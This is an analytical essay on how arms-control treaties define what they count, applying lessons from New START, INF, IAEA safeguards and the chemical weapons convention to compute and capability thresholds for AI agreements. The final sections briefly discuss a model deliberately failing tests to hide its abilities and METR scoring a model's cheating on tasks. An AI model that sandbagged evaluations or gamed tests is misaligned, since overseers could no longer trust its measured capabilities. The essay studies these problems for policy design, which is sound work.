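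The parties chose a fixed number because it is easy to check, but that does not explain why they settled on one per bomber. A full load of 16 or 20 would have been just as easy to verify. Kristensen asked at the time why they had not used ten, as in START I, or twelve, a middling load. At ten per bomber, the American total in 2022 would have been 1,807, so the United States would have needed fewer missile warheads or a higher limit. The US government's analysis justifies the low count on the ground that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) adds that bomber crews can be recalled, and that American negotiators had sought favourable treatment for bombers for some 40 years.

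Kristensen estimated in 2010 that New START's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead left out about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads. The rule also changed the incentives. Under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States had counted the weapons stored at its bomber bases, and it had moved many of them to central storage. Under New START, a base with 22 nuclear bombers counted as 22 warheads even if its bunkers held hundreds. This left room under the limit for a country to put more warheads on its missiles.

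The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the rule could equally be said to overcount, since the bombers were normally empty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Russia's early declaration of 1,537 deployed warheads included 76 that were counted only because of the rule. The reply is reasonable in peacetime but weaker in a crisis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimated that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, which would not have changed the treaty count under the old rule.

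New START's good definitions did not ensure that inspections and data sharing would continue. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. It promised to stay within the limits but stopped allowing the inspections and sharing the data that would have shown whether it did, according to NTI. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally, but the United States did not respond, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

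### Missile ranges

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 to remove the nuclear missiles that threatened Europe. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including conventional ones. As Glaser (2023) points out in *Toward Verifiable Definitions of a Nuclear Weapon*, the ban therefore covered some missiles outside the original concern, but the parties did not have to distinguish nuclear missiles from conventional ones.

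The treaty still had to specify how to measure range, because a missile flies farther with a lighter payload. For a new ballistic missile, which coasts to its target after its engines burn out, the treaty used the longest distance it had flown in a test. For a new cruise missile, which is powered throughout its flight, it used the distance the missile could cover before its fuel ran out. Radars and satellites could track a ballistic missile's test flights but could not measure the size of a cruise missile's fuel tank.

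Both rules eventually caused disputes. In 2012 Russia flew a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, slightly farther than 5,500 kilometres, and later tested it at around 2,000. The long flight put the RS-26 outside the INF Treaty, although it seemed well suited to targets in Europe. The United States also accused Russia of violating the treaty with a cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia said that its range was 480 kilometres, but American officials said that Russia had flown it well beyond 500 from a fixed launcher. The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) concludes that it was ineffective in the end. The United States withdrew in 2019. By 1991, though, the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty, so the range limits had achieved most of their purpose long before these disputes.

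### Kilograms of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors could easily miss a workshop where someone was assembling a bomb, so they track the plutonium and uranium that a bomb would need. They measure these in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235.

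A country may legally hold far more than this. The significant quantity is the size of loss that inspectors should be able to detect. The agency also aims to detect a loss within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within about a year for material that would need much more processing.

The figures include an allowance for losses during manufacture, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Critics at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, have argued that a skilled designer would need much less than the official amounts. If they are right, a thief could take enough for a bomb and stay below the threshold. Conversely, a couple of used fuel assemblies from an ordinary power reactor hold roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, but nobody could use it in a bomb without first extracting it from intensely radioactive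 fuel.

Large plants make even a clear threshold hard to apply. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency could not detect the loss of a single significant quantity from a year's bookkeeping, so it also uses cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

### A ban by purpose, with lists

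The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The ban resembles the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, but the chemical convention adds three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and which plants international inspectors routinely visit:

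- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of them in total, for purposes such as testing protective equipment.
- Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas. For most chemicals on this list, declarations start at 1 tonne per plant per year and routine inspections at 10 tonnes.
- Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which manufacturers use in large amounts to make plastics. Declarations start at 30 tonnes per plant per year and inspections at 200.

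Chlorine is on none of the lists because so many industries need it. The general ban still forbids using it as a weapon, which international investigators concluded Syrian aircraft had done. The nerve agent used in the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, was also unlisted at the time, and its use was just as illegal.

The lists do not narrow the ban, because they only determine what must be declared and inspected, and the ban also covers unlisted substances. In the biological weapons talks, Western governments feared that lists would have a narrowing effect. But the general ban does not help an inspector find anything. A laboratory that makes a few kilograms of an unlisted poison may never appear in a declaration.

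### Defining what is not a nuclear weapon

New START did not have to define a nuclear weapon because it counted cone-shaped reentry vehicles and aircraft. An agreement that covered weapons in storage would need a definition. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not provide one, although it uses the term throughout. Glaser, a Princeton physicist, traces formal definitions back to a 1954 treaty and finds the same flaw in all of them. They describe what the weapon does, typically that it releases nuclear energy in an explosion, and an inspector cannot confirm that without setting it off.

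American and Russian weapons laboratories began working on the problem in the early 1990s. Researchers have since tried measuring an object's attributes, such as whether it contains plutonium, and comparing its radiation with that of a known warhead. Either measurement could reveal how the weapon is built, so researchers put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector, who sees only a yes or a no. Such devices have proved hard to certify. The host has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged the answer.

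Glaser proposes to start by defining what is not a nuclear weapon. An object would pass if its neutron or gamma radiation stayed below an agreed level, or if the inspector could see that it was something harmless. New START set a precedent by letting inspectors use neutron detectors to confirm that an object on the front of a missile was not nuclear. The instruments are simple, and the host reveals no secrets because the objects under test are not supposed to be weapons.

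The same idea could support a limit on all warheads. Suppose a country declares 20 weapons at a site where inspectors find 50 containers. The inspectors test only the other 30. If two of those fail, they count as weapons, and the total becomes 22 without the inspectors having to prove that anything is a weapon.

Glaser acknowledges that neutron counts work for weapons with kilograms of plutonium, but that a weapon containing only uranium emits hardly any neutrons and would pass. Gamma methods might detect it, but he says they still need work. A harmless object can also fail. American laboratories have long used a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball for radiation experiments, and inspectors would need to check it visually. The parties would also have to agree on the smallest object worth testing, since crews inserted the nuclear core of the Nagasaki bomb only hours before its use.

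### Five tests for a definition

No treaty sets out the following tests as a list. They are a synthesis of the agreements above and of the earlier failures over terms such as "heavy" missiles:

1. Both sides can count the unit in the same way. A silo or a kilogram of plutonium meets this test, and an "incident" does not.
2. The threshold comes with a method of measurement, as the INF range limits did.
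3. An outside verifier, meaning anyone who checks compliance without controlling the system, can obtain the evidence.
4. The text says in advance how to treat a doubtful case.
5. The parties can revise the definition without renegotiating the whole agreement.

Meeting the evidence test usually requires compromises on the other tests. Under New START, inspectors could count warheads accurately on missiles, which both governments let them look at, but not for bombers, because Russia would not open the bunkers. A drafter should therefore find out what access the parties will grant before choosing the unit to count.

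New START relied mainly on talks for doubtful cases. A party that thought its own actions might look ambiguous had to take steps to reassure the other, and a party that saw a new kind of weapon emerging could raise it in a joint commission. Neither rule settled how to count the weapon in the meantime. Glaser's proposal is firmer because an object that fails the test counts until someone shows otherwise. START I had a similar rule for empty silos. This presumption causes false alarms, but it puts the burden of proof on the side that has the information.

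A definition may go unrevised even when it can be changed. The significant quantity is a technical figure that the IAEA uses in planning inspections, so changing it would not require a new treaty. Yet the agency has kept the figure for plutonium at 8 kilograms through decades of criticism.

The tighter AI clause in the hospital example would do poorly on these tests, because it includes no method for measuring its computing threshold and State B cannot check the figure. A presumption like Glaser's would help. Any model involved in a cross-border break-in would count as above the threshold unless its operator produced records showing that it was below. State A would then sometimes have to report break-ins by small models, but that seems tolerable because a report takes only a phone call.

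## Defining covered AI by computing power

Several laws and treaty proposals give a number for the computing threshold that the tighter clause in the hospital example left blank, and some also explain how to measure it. Most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. Drafters write these large totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴ (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and 10²⁵ (ten times as much).

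### Two ways to estimate it

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate it. The first starts from the hardware:

*training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation*

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves, since chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. The second method starts from the model:

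*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

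The second formula can mislead because it assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, and many recent models use only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵. The EU's threshold for extra duties, 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between the two.

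A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of Nvidia's widely used H100, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second if we assume 40 percent utilisation. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a cluster of 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

| Training compute | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
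| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 495 years | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

These times depend on the assumptions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s would need only two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 50 percent utilisation and a less precise number format that makes the chips about twice as fast.

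### Why drafters choose it

Most drafters would prefer to regulate what a model can do. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt superintelligence development, say this explicitly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers do know roughly how much computing they will use, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

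Large training runs also need a lot of equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), so 100,000 would draw around 100 megawatts and need matching cooling equipment. Like a missile silo, and unlike a germ culture, such a site is large enough that an outside verifier might notice it.

Computing thresholds also spare small developers, because training runs below the threshold avoid most of the regulatory burden. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts this among the main advantages of such thresholds.

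### The thresholds now in law or proposed

The AI Act has two thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its "cumulative" training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

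The lower figure depended on a judgement about which models the law should cover. The Commission's working paper had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that several of the small models it had used as examples were academic research projects that the law was not meant to cover.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting both integer and floating-point operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ figure. The figure has become a common reference point for extra scrutiny, and American negotiators would probably have it in mind, although neither law is an arms control measure.

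The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires inspectors from both the United States and China to approve any run above 10²². It also requires each government to move every "covered chip cluster" into declared facilities, and defines such a cluster as any set of connected AI chips with "aggregate effective computing capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would qualify.

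Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call AI development "large-scale" if it uses "thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months". They avoid a fixed number so that the definition can change with the most advanced models. They also avoid tying it to today's best chips, since the computing power of an industrial cluster may one day be available to consumers.

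| Text | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Documentation and a summary of training data |
| AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment and incident reports |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Advance approval by inspectors |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
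| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Declared and monitored facility |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips for months | None; it marks the scope of their study |

Baker and colleagues' definition suits a research paper better than a treaty, because one government could read it as 2,000 chips for two months (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the assumptions above) and another as 9,000 chips for six months (nearly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

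The fixed numbers differ even more. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that specify the size of training run to ban. The limits ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, describes its numbers as guesses that need further study.

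### What to include in the count

Two honest engineers can get different totals for the same model if the text does not specify which operations to count.

**Number format.** Computers store numbers with different degrees of precision. A chip can perform roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If a treaty converted everything into 16-bit equivalents, a developer could halve its count by switching to 8 bits. The Commission avoids this by counting operations in every format equally. Scher and colleagues use the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The two rules agree on 8-bit training but can differ on 32-bit training. If one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a 32-bit training run of 6 × 10²³ operations would be legal under the Commission's rule with a limit of 10²⁴, but Scher and colleagues' rule would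 count it as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and prohibit it.

**Synthetic data and reinforcement learning.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. With both methods, producing the training material can take more computing than learning from it. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing used to generate all 100. Suppose the samples are equally long and come from a model the same size as the one being trained. Generating them takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and training on them takes 6. Training on 10 samples therefore takes 60 units of computing and generating 100 takes 200, so the rule raises the count from 60 to 260.

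The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that is publicly available, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. On its face, this would let a company lower its total by publishing the data it generated. The guidelines also leave out the training of reward models (separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning) and experiments whose results the developer throws away.

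**Fine-tuning** is further training that adapts an existing model. If the original developer does it, the EU adds the computing to the model's total. Another company becomes responsible as a new provider only if its modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead sets a flat limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of any model that predates the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and people had downloaded copies of many of them. An agreement could not easily stop people from using those copies, but it might stop large modifications. If a company used 10²⁴ FLOP to adapt a downloaded model that originally took 5 × 10²⁵, the modification would take 2 percent of the original compute, which is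 well below the EU threshold but ten times the draft agreement's limit.

In **distillation**, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The Commission does not count the computing used to train the parent. A student that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train therefore stays far below the EU's upper threshold, even if its parent took 10²⁶. Adding the parent's total would close this gap but cause many false alarms, since a small translation program for phones could then count as a frontier model. As a compromise, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a student of a frontier model only if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act's definitions closer to California's.

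**Chips at several sites.** A run's total FLOP does not depend on where the chips are, so splitting it between buildings should not affect whether it crosses a FLOP threshold. But splitting could let a government avoid a rule about clusters. It could divide 10,000 chips into 625 groups of 16, each just small enough to escape the rule. Working together at the speed assumed above, the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, although slow connections between sites would lengthen this. Scher and colleagues therefore treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition is harder to check than the speed of a cable because it depends on what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues also count scattered chips as one cluster if a single organisation controls them.

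Even with these rules, the result is an estimate. The Commission accepts a margin of error of 30 percent, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵. An error of that size matters little if the consequence is more paperwork, but it would matter more if two rival governments had agreed to ban anything above the line. The Commission also depends on developers to report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the other jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to confirm them.

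### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to become good enough at breaking into computers to worry both governments. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so a later developer can reach the same level with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement has fallen by a factor of three each year. If the yearly factor is *r*, the requirement after *t* years is 10²⁶/*r*ᵗ FLOP. The table shows this requirement for factors of 3 and 6, along with the number of chips that could perform that much computing in 29 days.

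| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3× a year | Chips | FLOP needed at 6× a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 7.7 × 10²² | 77 |

After two years, an equally worrying model needs 9 or 36 times less computing. It would fall far below a treaty threshold still set at 10²⁶ operations, so the treaty would not cover it.

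The smooth decline in the table is an average, and real progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, by itself cut the computing power required about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The threefold figure is also based on how well models predict text, so the computing power needed for a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, could fall faster or more slowly.

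Some capable models were already below the legal thresholds in 2025. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as near the state of the art that August. It was trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's upper threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. A US–China agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have left out one of China's best-known models.

The computing power used to train the most advanced systems doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which means a sixteenfold increase in two years. A fixed threshold that once covered only a few leading models therefore begins to cover ordinary ones. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had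 urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

These two trends call for opposite corrections. The obvious remedy for covering too many ordinary models is to raise the threshold, but it should come down if dangerous abilities require less computing power. The choice depends on what the parties fear. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", so a threshold that rises as the technology advances makes sense. Governments that worry about a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, need a falling threshold, because a model that can give such help remains dangerous after better models overtake it.

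### Computing after training

Training compute also leaves out inference, the computing a model uses to answer a question or perform a task. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ if the model can use much more computing for each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the trade-off surely varies between tasks. Repeated attempts help most where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and hacking. But the paper also compared the existing training thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

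*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining training and inference compute by taking a weighted sum of their logarithms. If both had equal weight, ten times more inference would make up for ten times less training. If inference had half the weight of training, it would take a hundred times more. The paper calls the method imperfect, and it would be hard to use in a treaty. The parties would have to agree on the weights, and a developer could not declare a model's inference compute in advance, because a user can later decide to run the same model a thousand times longer.

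A single task also takes little computing power. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens, so a thousand attempts take 2 × 10¹⁷. One chip at 40 percent utilisation could finish them in about eight minutes. To police this, a state would have to inspect ordinary commercial use. Scher and colleagues therefore argue for stopping early, because once a dangerous model exists, a government has to control how people run it as well as how companies train it, which would be far more intrusive.

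### Falling thresholds, chip counts and filters

The simplest way to account for efficiency gains is to lower the threshold on a schedule, for instance by a factor of three every year. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an expert panel revise the limits regularly. Either procedure would be faster than renegotiating a treaty.

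But lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can find most facilities with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller data centres are harder to tell apart from other buildings. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If the threshold fell threefold each year, the number of chips needed for a one-month run at the threshold would drop from 100,000 to about 11,000 in two years, close to the point where detection becomes unreliable, and would be far below that point by the fourth year. A state that hides its chips might already be able to conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 of them.

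The 10²⁴ limit already has this problem, since 1,000 chips could pass it in a month. Scher and colleagues seem aware of this, which is why they add the 16-chip rule and a ban on much AI research. The research ban is meant to slow the efficiency gains that make small clusters dangerous. It might work, but it would restrict thousands of scientists, and neither government has shown any interest in it.

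Counting chips has some advantages over counting operations. Inspectors can count hardware without knowing what it has computed, just as New START's inspectors could count silos without knowing the war plan. A chip limit also restrains inference, because the same chips can be used for both training and inference. Measuring chips in H100-equivalents can also account for better hardware, since a chip four times as fast as an H100 counts as four.

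Efficiency gains also weaken chip limits. If algorithms improve threefold every year, in four years 16 H100-equivalents could do what takes about 1,300 today. Chip limits cause many false alarms too, because a cluster that forecasts the weather counts the same as one that trains a language model. The draft agreement would also cover military and intelligence data centres. It allows less intrusive inspections there, but governments want rivals to visit these sites least of all.

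A more modest reply is to use computing power only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The AI Act mostly works this way. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but the developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities. This resembles Glaser's presumption for nuclear weapons. The exact threshold also matters less, because officials can correct the error when it wrongly includes or misses a model.

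A filter can have a low threshold because developers above it face few obligations. For the notification clause in the hospital example, the two governments might set the threshold at 10²⁴ and accept that it would cover many harmless models, whose developers would only have to keep records and report break-ins. That threshold would have covered DeepSeek-V3. It would still miss a small model that uses a lot of computing power for inference, unless the clause also kept the presumption about cross-border break-ins.

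The Commission itself would be harder to copy. It can hear a developer's arguments and overrule them, and no comparable body has authority over both the United States and China. Each government would have to judge its own companies' exceptions or ask the other to accept them. The two governments would also need to agree on the evidence. When a developer contests its classification, the Commission looks at scores on standard tests of ability, so a filter based on computing power still requires assessing what a model can do in contested cases.

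## Defining covered AI by tested capability

A capability-based definition covers a model for what it can do, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. Capability is closer to what governments fear than any count of training operations, but it has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on how the model is tested. A capability evaluation tests a model with stated tools, a stated budget and a stated number of attempts, and changing any of these can move the model across a threshold.

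### The levels that companies use

The most detailed capability thresholds now in use are in AI companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model needs strong safeguards before release if it reaches High, and also during development if it reaches Critical, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

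Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy. CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns new ones. The policy's latest revision, in May 2026, changed CB-2. The CB-1 wording below comes from *CB Threat Models*, a summary that predates the revision. The CB-2 wording follows the paraphrase of the new version in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

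| Level | What the model can do | What a tester would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Which targets are "reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Without human help, build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or attack hardened targets in new ways, given only a broad goal | How many is "many", and what makes an attack new |
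| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | How much help is significant, and compared with what |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon | Who is world-leading, and how to compare a model with them |

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. At least one word in each row could cause the same trouble as "heavy" did in 1972.

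OpenAI's cyber levels are easier to test than the weapons levels because an attack on a computer either works or fails, while the weapons levels compare people who have the model with people who do not. For its own biological level, OpenAI fixed the baseline by measuring a novice's progress against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, the threshold would rise as ordinary software improved. Researchers can give one group of novices the model and another group only older tools, but neither group can safely go as far as making a weapon.

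The CB-2 revision may have changed which models the threshold covers. The old text described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model that halved the time such a team needs but could not replace its best scientist would arguably be above the old threshold and below the new one. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy since September 2023, four of them from 2026. One of these corrected the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because readers had noticed that "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Frequent corrections are sensible in a company policy, but the other party to a treaty would want a say in each one.

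OpenAI and Anthropic also decide for themselves whether their models have reached a level. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the group's role more loosely, saying that it "may" review the company's determinations. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic conceded in February that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

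### How OpenAI applied "Critical"

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it. If a treaty duty began when a model "reaches" a level, the parties could disagree about which date counted.

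Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did well again and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it then broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

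OpenAI concluded that this evidence, taken together, met the threshold. That conclusion seems reasonable, and the company had a commercial interest in reaching the opposite one. But a government that wanted to avoid the label could point out that the evidence covers only two systems, a browser and an operating system, while the threshold requires "many".

The wording also differs slightly: the 2025 threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", while both 2026 posts refer only to "the model". OpenAI probably meant the same thing, since it explained the level as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". In a treaty, however, a party whose model was harmless without its tools could use the omission of "tool-augmented" to argue that the model did not meet the threshold.

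*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, faults the framework for containing almost nothing about the tests themselves. OpenAI can therefore make a threshold harder or easier to reach by changing the tests, without changing the threshold's wording. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version of the framework in August. Governments may eventually take over some of these decisions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in late November that independent testers examine advanced models and that the government have the power to block unsafe ones.

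### Superintelligence

The draft agreements in the previous section rely mainly on computing limits, but they also have to define superintelligence because their purpose is to prevent it. *Article II* of the early draft covers any AI so superhuman in its thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is narrower in some ways and wider in others than Bostrom's, which is an intellect that surpasses the best human brains in practically every field. A system that was brilliant at designing pathogens and poor at everything else might meet the draft's definition but not Bostrom's. A system that could kill a million people, but no more, would not meet the draft's definition.

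The word "could" also makes the definition depend on conditions outside the model. The same model might be able to destroy humanity this year but not later, once governments have stockpiled vaccines and secured their laboratories.

No one can safely run a full test of whether an AI system could destroy humanity, because a positive result would be the catastrophe. Testers could set smaller tasks, such as breaking into a network or copying itself to another computer, but a model that succeeded at these might still fail at the rest. A model might also fail on purpose to hide its ability, and one capable of planning humanity's destruction would have an obvious reason to do so. A simulation would not be conclusive either, because its designers would have to foresee how a superhuman opponent might act. Glaser found a similar flaw in definitions of nuclear weapons, although a government can test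 a bomb underground without causing a catastrophe.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids this problem by not requiring the test. Article I states that nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, and bans activities that materially advance toward it. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The definition of superintelligence therefore states what the treaty is for but is not what inspectors check, much like "strategic offensive arms" in New START. One power in the draft does depend on capability, since the proposed international agency could pause a permitted training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but the text does not explain what counts as worrisome.

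Representative Greg Casar wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". Any law based on that slogan would have the same problem, because people may not learn that a system is too powerful until they have tried to control it and failed.

### One model, several scores

Narrower abilities can be tested, but the results can vary widely depending on how the test is scored. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it scored cheating in three ways. A model cheats when it gets the required result by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them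 as successes, and 71 hours under the third method.

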